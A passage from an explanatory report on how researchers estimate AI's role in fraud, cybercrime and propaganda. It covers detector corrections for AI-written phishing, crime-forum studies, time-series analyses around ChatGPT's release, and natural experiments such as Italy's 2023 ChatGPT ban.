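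News coverage can bias the count upward or downward. Rising public interest in deepfakes will bring more of them into the news. Once AI fraud becomes routine, editors may stop covering ordinary cases, and the number of reported incidents could fall even as the fraud grows.

### Software that looks for AI-written email

The study behind the OECD entry is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). It used malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025, rather than reports from victims or journalists. The researchers estimated that by the end of that period language models had written at least 51 percent of the spam and at least 14 percent of the business email compromise messages, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment.

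Nobody can know for certain whether a person or a language model wrote a given email from 2025, so such emails can't be used to check a detector's accuracy. Hao and colleagues instead measured false positives on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Almost no criminals wrote emails with language models then, so nearly every one that a detector flags as AI-written is a mistake. If it flags 400 out of 10,000 such emails, its false-positive rate is about 4 percent. To measure how often the detectors catch AI-written emails, the researchers generated a varied set with language models and counted how many the detectors flagged. They ran three detectors, and each showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. The estimates of 51 and 14 percent come from the most precise of the three.

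Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints the FBI received about business email compromise in 2025 had the AI label, or about 0.5 percent. The detectors' figure is about 25 times as high. The FBI's share may be somewhat low, because its breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the AI-labelled complaints. The two figures also measure different things, since Barracuda's covers emails it caught and the FBI's mostly covers emails that reached somebody. The likelier explanation for the gap is that victims cannot recognise AI-written emails, because a fluent, polite request for a bank transfer looks like ordinary office correspondence. It is also possible that AI-written emails fail more often.

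Barracuda's customers may not be typical either. Most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, which is where a language model would most help criminals who do not speak English well. Although the title of Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) refers to inboxes, the data cover only emails that the company's filters caught. If better wording helps messages evade filters, as Barracuda thinks likely, the AI-generated share of the spam that people receive could be higher than 51 percent.

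Researchers without a reliable detector cannot determine how many cases involved AI. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam texts posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply. ChatGPT spread in those years, but so did phishing kits, which are cheap packages with everything needed to set up a fraudulent website. The researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones, so they could not estimate how much of the rise had to do with AI.

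### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector flags some human-written emails and misses some AI-written ones, so the share it flags is not the true share. The two are related as follows, where the sensitivity is the proportion of AI-written emails that the detector catches:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

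true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, when they work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

A hypothetical detector with a false-positive rate of 4 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 42 percent of this year's spam as AI-written. The share that AI actually wrote is (0.42 − 0.04)/(0.80 − 0.04), or 50 percent. Out of 10,000 spam emails, AI would have written 5,000, and the detector would catch 4,000 of them. It would also flag 200 of the 5,000 that people wrote, for a total of 4,200, or 42 percent.

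The errors nearly cancel here, but not when AI use is rare. If the same detector flagged 5 percent of emails, the true share would be 1.3 percent, so the raw figure would overstate AI use almost fourfold.

Researchers cannot measure the detector's sensitivity on emails from early 2022, because criminals were not yet using ChatGPT. They have to generate the test emails themselves, but criminals may use other models or edit the results. If the true sensitivity in the example were 60 percent, the share of AI-written spam would be 68 percent, not 50. For a cautious estimate, researchers can assume that the detector catches every AI-written email. This gives the lowest share consistent with the data, 40 percent in the example, and does not require knowing how criminals prompt their chatbots.

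The false-positive rate can also go out of date, because people may not go on writing as they did in 2022. Spammers copy each other's templates, including AI-written ones, and grammar software smooths out everybody's prose. Suppose the rate had risen from 4 to 10 percent. With 42 percent of spam flagged, the corrected estimate of the AI-written share would fall only from 50 to 46 percent. With 14 percent of emails flagged, it would fall from 13 to 6 percent. Low estimates, such as the one for business email compromise, are therefore more sensitive to changes in the false-positive rate than the estimate for spam.

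The same arithmetic applies when people judge whether AI was used. If half of the victims of AI scams recognise the AI and nobody else suspects it, Gallup's 12 percent means that AI featured in 24 percent of scams. If 10 percent of the victims of other scams also wrongly suspect AI, the true share is 5 percent. Gallup could estimate the rate of wrong suspicion by borrowing the method of Hao and colleagues and putting the same question to people who lost money to a scam in, say, 2018, since nearly everyone in that group who said yes would be mistaken.

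### What offenders tell each other

Criminals know whether they use AI, and many discuss their work publicly. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They looked for threads containing words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "model", and kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

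That figure includes any thread with even one post containing the word "model", so it doesn't measure how many criminals use AI, or even how many discussions are about it. To find out what people were doing, two of the researchers analysed 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had found. The remaining 2,603 were selected by a small language model as threads that seemed to be about coding with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

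The researchers found much interest in AI but little sign that it had transformed cybercrime. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw. Beginners got little out of coding assistants, partly because they could not spot the mistakes and partly because ready-made attack scripts were already easy to get. Skilled programmers used chatbots for help they had previously found through search engines. Vendors advertised "dark AI" chatbots without safety restrictions, but hardly any customers described a success, and people who said they had built one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. AI had been adopted mainly in trades that already depended on automation and tiny profits, such as junk websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams.

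Some romance scammers complained that AI was bad for business. They said that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them, and that the rest had grown more suspicious. If they are right, AI prevented some frauds, which no count of AI cases could include.

The number of threads is also a poor guide to how much people use AI. Discussions about mass-producing web articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily, but Hughes and colleagues think people may have stopped asking for advice because the methods worked, not because they had stopped using them.

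Misclassification can distort the count, as it did when a language model was used to select relevant threads. About 80 percent of the threads it selected were relevant, but they gave a misleading picture because the model found the conversations about coding that it was prompted to find and missed other uses that turned out to be far more common. Nobody can correct the count without knowing how many relevant threads the model missed.

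The study covers forums that anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups, serious organised crime and government hackers. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 would therefore not show up. Some communities may also have moved to Telegram or Discord, and criminals have good reason to keep a profitable trick quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that earlier innovations soon produced a trade in tools and tutorials on the forums, and that they would expect to see one by now if AI were making a real difference. This is a good argument about tools that people can sell, but it is weaker when a gang earns more by using a method than by teaching it.

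The gap matters most for the costliest frauds. The FBI says that Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and that organised groups in Southeast Asia ran most of these scams using the forced labour of trafficked people. Those groups do not need a public forum for advice. Hughes and colleagues write that their data offer little direct insight into the use of AI in corporate and consumer fraud.

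A newer study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), comes to a partly similar conclusion. It analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web discussion forum. It arranged the communities by their role in a fraud, from hacking tools and stolen card numbers to attacks on banks and money laundering. Generative AI had spread rapidly in the communities where members swap knowledge, but very little in those concerned with carrying out frauds and extracting the money.

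Hughes and colleagues would probably not say "rapidly", but both studies found more talk about AI than signs of its use in operations. This may be because AI is little help in getting money out of a bank, or because the people who do that don't write much about their tools. The community about banks had only 1,476 posts in eight years, against 31,133 in the general fraud community, so a change there would be hard to see. In addition, 8.8 percent of users produced 48 percent of the content, so a few enthusiasts can make a technology look popular.

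The Dread study appeared in November 2026, but its data stop in January 2026, only weeks after the CrimeBB sample ends. Hughes and colleagues are confident about the period up to the end of 2025 and accept that 2026 could have brought a major change. Neither study can show what criminals have done with the more capable models released since.

### Deepfakes and misleading posts

Counts of AI-made misinformation usually begin with items that a journalist, a fact-checker or another user has noticed. In December 2024, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a review of cases that *Wired* had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For the deceptive ones, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that it would usually have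 been cheap.

The 78 cases are only those that *Wired* found, so the count is a poor measure of how common election deepfakes were. The second step of the review, which considers what would have happened in each case without AI, is more informative. But checking cases one at a time may miss an effect that comes from volume, since an actor and an editor who can make one fake video cheaply cannot make a thousand different ones.

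Counts on social media can be much larger. In a 2025 study, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write and rate corrections. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also slightly less believable and less harmful than the other misleading posts. Counting posts would therefore understate how many people saw AI-made falsehoods and might overstate the harm from each viewing. AI images may also be over-represented among the posts that get a note, because volunteers can debunk an image with obvious flaws faster than a misleading statistic.

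### Half of the messages and none of the harm

Even a perfect detector would measure only how much criminals use AI. Suppose a gang sends a million scam messages a month, all written by people, and one in 10,000 succeeds, which makes 100 victims a month. A year later, AI writes half of the messages. The table gives four ways this could have happened.

| What changed | Written by people | Written by AI | Victims | Added by AI |
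|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaced half of the human writing | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 0 |
| AI doubled the number of messages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 | +100 |
| AI replaced half of the human writing, and its messages work twice as well | 500,000 | 500,000 | 150 | +50 |
| AI doubled the number of messages, and people became warier of all of them | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 80 | −20 |

A detector would report 50 percent in every row. In the first row, AI-written messages deceived 50 people, and investigators could correctly label all 50 as AI cases. But the gang would have found 50 victims with human-written messages too, so AI changed only what the gang spent on wages.

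The evidence on malicious email does not show which row is closest to the truth. Barracuda reports that AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than human-written ones, but put no more pressure on the reader. That fits the first row, in which AI does the same job more neatly. The researchers also found batches of spam in which AI had reworded a single message many times, perhaps to get past filters or to test which version worked best. If the rewording worked, more messages would reach people, as in the second row, or more of the people who received them would respond, as in the third.

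How criminals use a language model may matter more than whether they use one. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that emails tailored to the recipient by AI got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails got about as many clicks whether a person or a language model wrote them. A detector would put both kinds of AI email in the same category, although only the personalised kind got many more clicks than a human-written template.

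The share of cases in which AI was used can set an upper limit on how much AI increased the total. If AI featured in 12 percent of scams and the other 88 percent would have happened anyway, criminals' use of AI cannot have increased the number of scams by more than 12/88, or about 14 percent. This holds only if the 12 percent includes every scam that involved AI, which Gallup does not claim, and if AI did not indirectly help with the rest, for example by giving a gang more time to make phone calls. The estimate for spam sets no upper limit, because 51 percent is a minimum.

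An email security company could narrow the possibilities by publishing the total number of malicious emails, the AI share, and how often recipients fall for emails made with and without AI. A steady total would be evidence against the second and fourth rows, and equal success rates would be evidence against the third. But even if the total were steady, AI might have increased the number of malicious emails if it would otherwise have fallen.

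## Before-and-after comparisons around a model's release

In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a trend to the figures before a certain date, extend it beyond that date, and treat the gap between the extended trend and the actual figures as the effect of whatever happened then. The forecast of losses reported to the FBI used the same principle, but it was based on only three growth rates. Weekly figures give a better estimate of the trend, and the obvious date to test for AI is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

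### The equation, term by term

The standard equation is

reports in week *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × *after* + β₃ × *weeks since release* + error

β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the prior trend, the weekly change in reports before the release. *After* equals 0 before the release and 1 from then on, so β₂ is an immediate, lasting jump. β₃ is the change in slope, which lets the effect grow or fade each week after the release. The error is the variation the other terms don't explain. Without the β₂ and β₃ terms, the equation gives the baseline, and those two terms together give the estimated effect.

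Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, fitted this equation to two series. One came from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report the IP addresses (numbers that identify machines on the internet) used to attack or spam their servers. AbuseIPDB publishes only the latest 30 days of data, so they recovered older figures from copies in the Internet Archive. The resulting series has 464 million reported addresses, covering January 2022 to October 2023. This total appears to be a sum of weekly counts, so an address reported in 20 weeks would count 20 times. The other series came from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams, and covered 281,115 reports from January 2021 to 10 October 2023.

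The first version of the paper, from May 2025, gives these weekly estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the effects:

| Term | Malicious IP addresses | Crypto scam reports |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Prior trend | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change of slope | −16,670 (−35,300 to +1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |

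The release came after about 48 weeks of IP data. The fitted line at that point is 3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110, or about 4.61 million addresses a week, and the jump of 1,120,000 is 24 percent of that. Ten weeks later, the baseline is 4.75 million and the estimated effect is 1,120,000 − 10 × 16,670, or about 950,000 extra addresses a week. For the crypto scams, the fitted level just before the release is about 950 reports a week, and the jump is 76 percent of that.

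Both jumps are more than four standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. By the rule of 2.8, a jump of about 700,000 addresses a week, or 15 percent, had an 80 percent chance of being detected in the IP series. With the FBI's annual losses, only a far larger percentage jump could be detected as reliably.

Luu and Samuel checked whether the result depended on treating the weeks as independent. They refitted the equation with an ARIMA model, which allows part of one week's error to carry over into the next. In the IP series, about 60 percent carried over, and the interval for the jump widened to between 518,000 and 1.72 million, still well above zero. However, the four main estimates in this check match the original ones to the last printed digit, which is unusual for a separately fitted model, so the check may be less independent than it looks. For the crypto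 series, they also added the price of Bitcoin, since higher prices might attract more criminals. The jump fell only slightly, to 700 reports a week, with an interval from 58 to 1,342.

That crypto check is much weaker than it appears. Its standard error is 328, so it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a jump only if the jump was at least about 920 reports a week, which would nearly double the level before the release. If the true effect is small, a significant estimate below that size probably exaggerates it. The change in slope was also no longer significant, though Luu and Samuel still describe a sustained rise in crypto scams.

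The paper says in its limitations section that observational data often miss confounding factors and that readers should interpret causality with caution. Its hypothesis, too, is only that the release "is associated with" more malicious activity. Both series probably did change around the end of 2022, but it is much less clear that criminals using ChatGPT caused the change.

### An effect within days

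A jump in the equation means the full effect arrives in the first week. For IP addresses, criminals would have had to discover ChatGPT, find a use for it and raise reported attacks worldwide by a quarter almost immediately.

Other evidence suggests that criminals adopted generative AI slowly. Hao and colleagues ran detectors on malicious emails and found a steady rise in AI writing after the release. A November 2023 study of crime forums by the security company Sophos found a lot of scepticism about generative AI. Its follow-up about a year later, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet*, found that only "a handful" of people on those forums were beginning to work it into their methods, mostly for spam and for gathering information about targets. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of a transformation even by the end of 2025. Slow adoption should appear in the equation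 as an upward change of slope.

In the IP series the slope changed in the opposite direction. The decline of 16,670 a week adds up to about 780,000 over the 47 weeks to the end of the data, which cancels 70 percent of the initial jump of 1.12 million, although Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial compared with the jump. Over that period the effect falls from 24 percent of the baseline to about 6 percent. If the trends continued, it would reach zero after 67 weeks, in the spring of 2024.

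The decline is uncertain. At one end of its interval, the whole jump would have disappeared by about July 2023, and at the other, the effect would have grown slightly. The prior trend is uncertain too, with an interval from just below zero to 28,700 extra addresses a week, and the baseline for late 2023 depends on extending that trend for almost a year. The data therefore support a fairly precise estimate of the effect in the weeks around the release, but a very imprecise one for the following autumn.

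Luu and Samuel suggest that the effect may have faded because people became more aware of AI scams and security software improved. Better security software could explain some of the decline, but awareness of scams would not reduce most of what AbuseIPDB records. According to AbuseIPDB, criminals use automated software to scan and attack millions of targets around the clock. These attacks do not depend on persuading anyone, and they worked before ChatGPT.

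The crypto series fits gradual adoption better, since its slope rose after the release. But taken literally, the estimates imply that ChatGPT more than doubled crypto scams in ten months. By October 2023, the jump and the change in slope add up to about 1,180 extra reports a week, compared with a baseline of 1,140.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Its customers could not withdraw their money, and many other people had new reason to worry about theirs.

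This could have increased reports of crypto scams in several ways. People who discovered they had lost money may have looked for somewhere to report it. Others may have become suspicious of investments they had trusted until then. Criminals also had a new group of desperate people to approach with recovery scams, in which they offer to retrieve lost money for a fee. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) lists these among 19 common types of cryptocurrency abuse. In reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, recovery scams had the highest median loss of any type, $1,700.

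Controlling for the price of Bitcoin does not remove this problem. The price may reflect how attractive cryptocurrency is to investors and thieves, but it does not measure how many people have money stuck in a bankrupt exchange. Weekly data cannot separate the two events by timing either, because only two or three weekly figures fall between them.

FTX's collapse is a poor explanation for the rise in the IP series, since there is no obvious reason a failed exchange would lead to more attacks on web servers. The best argument for Luu and Samuel's conclusion is that two websites recorded a jump at about the same time. But the two series could have risen for different reasons, and both depend on websites whose users and methods changed.

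### Changes in the reporting websites

TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* is dated 18 May 2022, but the crypto series starts in January 2021. The site held hundreds of reports when it opened, according to RTTNews' *TRM Labs Partners Crypto Industry To Launch Scam Reporting Platform*. The fitted line for 2021 averages more than 600 reports a week, so most of the early reports must have come from other sources.

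A likely source is BitcoinAbuse, an older reporting site. Gomez and colleagues found that it began sending its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023. On 11 October 2023, the day after the crypto series ends, TRM Labs (2023), which runs Chainabuse, announced that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined the two sites' past reports.

A new website can make a series appear to break even if the site grows smoothly. Suppose the older sources held steady, while Chainabuse started from zero at its launch and received 12.7 more reports each week than the week before, with no change in November 2022. Fitting the equation with a break on 30 November would still produce a jump of about 190 reports a week and a rise in slope of 10.2. This happens because a single straight line for the period before the release averages the flat months of 2021 with the growth after May 2022, and so predicts too few reports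 for 2023. Smooth growth could thus account for the entire change of slope in the crypto series and about a quarter of the jump. If Chainabuse grew especially fast around the end of 2022, it could account for more.

The records may also be incomplete. The equation forces the fitted lines to add up to the same total as the data, which is 281,115 reports, but the published estimates for the crypto series add up to only about 164,000. The paper does not explain the difference. About 74,000 of those 164,000 reports fall before the release, but BitcoinAbuse alone received roughly 116,000 in the same 23 months, judging by yearly totals from Gomez and colleagues. If the weekly series is missing many early reports, its baseline is too low and the estimated jump is too large.

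BitcoinAbuse's own figures show the opposite trend. The site received about 67,000 reports in 2022, or some 1,290 a week, but only about 630 a week in the first five months of 2023. It is more likely that people were already moving to Chainabuse, or that the site was losing popularity, than that ChatGPT had halved crypto scams. A before-and-after comparison on that site would still suggest that it had. Reports had also fallen by nearly half from 2020 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

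A report also does not always mean that a crime took place. BitcoinAbuse did not check what people submitted, and Gomez and colleagues found that entries in three of its six categories, including ransomware, were mostly spam with no information about abuse. Some genuine reports describe attempts that failed. The number of reports can therefore change a lot without any change in how many people lose money.

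AbuseIPDB has a similar problem with its reporters. Many of them use software that detects attacks and reports them automatically. According to AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, free accounts can make 1,000 requests a day, including reports and lookups, and verified webmasters can make 3,000. The jump of 1.12 million addresses a week is 160,000 a day, which 160 new free accounts could have produced if each reported 1,000 addresses a day that nobody else had reported. AbuseIPDB has also sold plans with higher reporting limits. There is no evidence that a group of heavy reporters joined at the end of 2022, but nobody can rule it out without a count of active accounts. Luu and Samuel noticed that the weekly figures fluctuated much more after the release than before, which might reflect changes in who was reporting.

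Such changes have affected other series. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, investigated a surge in its count of abusive domains. The number of reported domains had grown, but Spamhaus, one of its data suppliers, had also decided in late 2023 to keep a group of malicious domains on its list for longer, which raised the cumulative count considerably. ICANN could ask its suppliers about the surge, but a researcher with only the published series might have looked for a new kind of crime to explain it.

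### False dates and unaffected outcomes

Several inexpensive tests could show whether ChatGPT is a good explanation for these jumps.

The simplest test is to pretend that the release happened on other dates. Researchers refit the equation with a break in each possible week and compare the jumps. If 30 November 2022 gives by far the largest jump, something unusual probably happened around then. But if ten other weeks give jumps just as large, then 1.12 million is an ordinary swing for this series, whatever its standard error. The test works best on data from before the release, where any jump must have another cause. For the crypto series, an obvious false date to try is May 2022, when Chainabuse launched.

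For example, a hypothetical website receives 100 reports a week until early October 2022, eight weeks before the release. Then a large hosting company starts reporting automatically, and the number rises to 130 and stays there. The equation with a break at the end of November, fitted to the same number of weeks as the IP data, would give an immediate jump of 12 reports a week and a slope lower by about half a report a week. By October 2023, the estimated effect would be 12 fewer reports a week. The researcher would conclude that ChatGPT first increased attacks and then prevented them, although it had no effect. In the IP series, Luu and Samuel also found a jump followed by a decline. The false-date test would reveal the mistake, because a break in early October gives the full jump of 30 and no change of slope.

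This test can only find the approximate date of a change, so it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of FTX's collapse or a software update in the same week.

Outcomes that AI should not affect can help separate its effect from other changes. AbuseIPDB's *Report Categories* separates email spam, which includes phishing, from port scans, in which a program tries one entrance to a server after another. A chatbot in December 2022 could help somebody write a phishing email but could do very little for a port scan. If port scans rose by 20 percent after ChatGPT's release and phishing by 30 percent, the 20 percent presumably came from changes in reporting or in criminal activity generally. Phishing would have risen by only about 8 percent relative to port scans (1.30/1.20), and AI could account for at most that relative increase, as long as the reporting of both had changed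 equally. If only phishing had risen, the evidence that ChatGPT contributed would be much stronger.

Another category covers web crawlers that copy pages against the owner's wishes. An increase there could come from companies collecting text to train AI models, which would be an effect of AI that few people would call cybercrime.

For crypto scams, researchers could compare romance and investment scams, which require a lot of writing, with thefts by malware that replaces a copied payment address with the thief's. They could not rely on the categories victims choose, because Gomez and colleagues found that most people who selected "blackmail scam" were describing threats to release sexual images, for which the site had a separate category. The team's classifier, which uses a language model to read each description, is probably accurate enough for this comparison. The types it assigned were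 right 92 percent of the time, and it found 87 percent of the cases it should have found.

Unaffected outcomes will be harder to find for models released now. AI agents can carry out parts of an attack by themselves, so port scans and password guessing may no longer qualify.

A control series tracks a comparison group that must have gone through the same changes in reporting but had less exposure to AI. Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would strengthen the method, but they did not use one. They expected AI to increase crime in both of the series they analysed, so neither can serve as a control for the other. Knowing the number of active reporters would also help, because researchers could then calculate reports per account and check whether the jump was still there.

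### A propaganda site with a known date of adoption

Criminals could start using ChatGPT when it was released, but a before-and-after comparison is more convincing if researchers know when somebody actually did. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found such a case in DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and had made-up journalists. A Russian influence operation used the site to spread false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people shared it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

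Most of the site's content was filler to make it look like a real newspaper. Until September 2023 the operators copied articles from other outlets, mainly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From 20 September the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere that day. One article from the first day contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included fragments of the operators' prompts, such as an instruction to take a cynical tone about the US government. Wack and colleagues could therefore date the change from the articles.

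The researchers downloaded an almost complete record of the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the operation in December 2023, so the operators could not yet have been reacting to the publicity. The main analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had cut back sharply in the two months before the change, so a comparison with those months would have made the increase look larger. Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the slump as their main baseline. They also compared weekly article counts on either side of the date with a regression discontinuity analysis, a close relative of the interrupted time series, and found a significant increase.

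Copying an article takes almost no work, so the language model probably increased output by giving the operators more articles to choose from. They began to use Russian-language state media, which the model translated, and Fox News, whose articles it rewrote with the slant they wanted. The leaked fragments show that they also used a model to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish. The range of topics widened. On a measure of how evenly an article's text is spread over different topics, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site gave more attention to guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

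To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and showed each of 880 American adults articles from one of the two periods. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups of readers also found the website about equally credible, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported *p*-value of 0.513 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly ±0.036 around that difference. Credibility is therefore very unlikely to have fallen enough to offset 2.4 times as many articles, at least for articles about Ukraine.

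The evidence that AI changed this operation is much stronger than the evidence about cybercrime in general, because the jump coincides with a change in the articles and there is a clear account of how AI could have caused it. But Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time. The operators may have reduced output in the summer because they were preparing to relaunch a bigger site, perhaps with more money or staff. In that case, some of the growth would have happened without a language model.

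The result is also weak evidence about the total amount of misinformation. Wack and colleagues studied one site, and they could identify it as a user of AI partly because its operators were careless. If this site had been one of ten that each published 100 articles a day, and only it had adopted AI, total output would have risen from 1,000 to 1,140 articles a day, or 14 percent. The total would have risen by less if the operators had moved staff from other sites to this one, and by more if other propagandists had copied the method.

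Publishing more articles does not necessarily reach more people, either. The study measured what the site published and how readers in a survey reacted to it, but not how many people visited. Most of the articles were versions of stories that already existed elsewhere. The site's most successful inventions, such as the yacht story, were carefully made falsehoods, and it published only a small number of these, over a dozen in all. The articles around them may have made them more believable, but nobody has measured how many more people believed them because a language model wrote those articles.

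## Comparing places and groups with different access to AI

Researchers can remove some of the changes that distort a before-and-after comparison by also following a group that had less access to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group over the same period.

Suppose fraud reports rise from 1,000 to 1,260 a year in a region where criminals get an AI tool, and from 800 to 960 in a neighbouring region where they don't. Reports in the exposed region rose by 260. They rose by 160 next door without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is 260 − 160, or 100 extra reports. The same calculation as a regression equation is

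reports in region *i* in year *t* = αᵢ + λₜ + β × *AI*ᵢₜ + error

αᵢ is each region's own starting level, 1,000 or 800, which takes care of permanent differences such as population. λₜ is the change that both regions share, here 160 in the second year. *AI*ᵢₜ equals 1 for the exposed region once it has the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect, 100. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression, because it has a fixed term for every place and another for every period.

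The result depends on parallel trends, the assumption that reports in both regions would have changed alike if neither had got the tool. "Alike" could mean by the same number or by the same percentage. The neighbour's reports grew by 20 percent. If reports in the exposed region would also have grown by 20 percent without the tool, they would have reached 1,200, so the tool added only 60.

| | Before | After | Change |
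|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison region | 800 | 960 | +160 (20%) |
| Exposed region | 1,000 | 1,260 | +260 (26%) |
| Exposed region without AI, if it had added the same number | 1,000 | 1,160 | +160 (16%) |
| Exposed region without AI, if it had grown by the same percentage | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 (20%) |

A regression on raw counts assumes that both regions would otherwise have grown by the same number of reports, while a regression on logarithms assumes the same percentage. Earlier data may not show which assumption is better. If both regions had also grown by 20 percent in the previous year, the neighbour would have started that year with 667 reports, compared with 640 if both had added 160. The difference of 27 is about the size of the chance variation in such a count.

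Chance also affects the estimate. If reports are independent, the standard error of this comparison is √(1,000 + 1,260 + 800 + 960), or about 63, and the minimum detectable effect is nearly 180 reports. An estimate of 60 or 100 reports would not be statistically significant. Subtracting the comparison group removes shared changes but adds that group's random variation.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

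On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after responding to the concerns. People who take up AI voluntarily usually differ from people who don't, but the ban applied to everybody in Italy at once. Economists have used the ban to study software developers, because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a dated public record of their work.

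In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, first drafted while Italy's ChatGPT ban was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They measured output as the chance of publishing a software release, which is about 2.4 percent a day, and reported that it fell by about half among Italian developers in the first two working days of the ban. The drop occurred only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 to 91 percent. Of the 16 estimates in their main results, this was the only statistically significant one, and chance alone would produce about one.

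*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the next version of the paper, did not reproduce the headline finding. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on output. The chance that an Italian user did productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points, from a base of about 23 percent, with an interval from −0.9 to +2.1 points. Italians closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests), but this result was no longer significant at the 5 percent level after correcting for the number of tests. Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were active on more days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that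 beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italian productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, and by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users.

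Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to see the effects on work that takes weeks. However, their own weekly estimates show the largest drop in the first week of the ban, about 8 percent below the week before. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied that same week, so the disagreement must have other sources too. One paper counts contributions while the other records whether a user made any that day, they use different comparison countries, and Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" group includes about half of all users.

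Kreitmeir and Raschky say Italian developers could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard, while Bonabi and colleagues say neither had launched in Europe yet. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code, kept working throughout, so both papers estimate the effect of losing one chatbot rather than losing access to AI altogether.

### What earlier trends can prove

Nobody can observe whether Italian developers would have kept pace with French ones without the ban, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it. Both Italian studies passed this check, although passing is less reassuring than it sounds.

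A test on noisy data can easily miss a real difference. In the study by Bonabi and colleagues, the weekly estimates before the ban have standard errors of about 4 percentage points, so a gap in any one week would have to be about 11 percent to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. They attribute a 6.4 percent fall in productivity to the ban. Relative to the comparison countries, Italian productivity was 6.0 percent higher eight weeks before the ban, and 6.6 percent higher seven weeks before, than in the last week before it. Neither difference is significant, but both are about as large as the effect attributed to the ban. Most of this gap had closed a month before the ban. Averaging only the last four weekly estimates before the ban, instead of all eight, reduces the estimated fall in productivity to about 4 percent.

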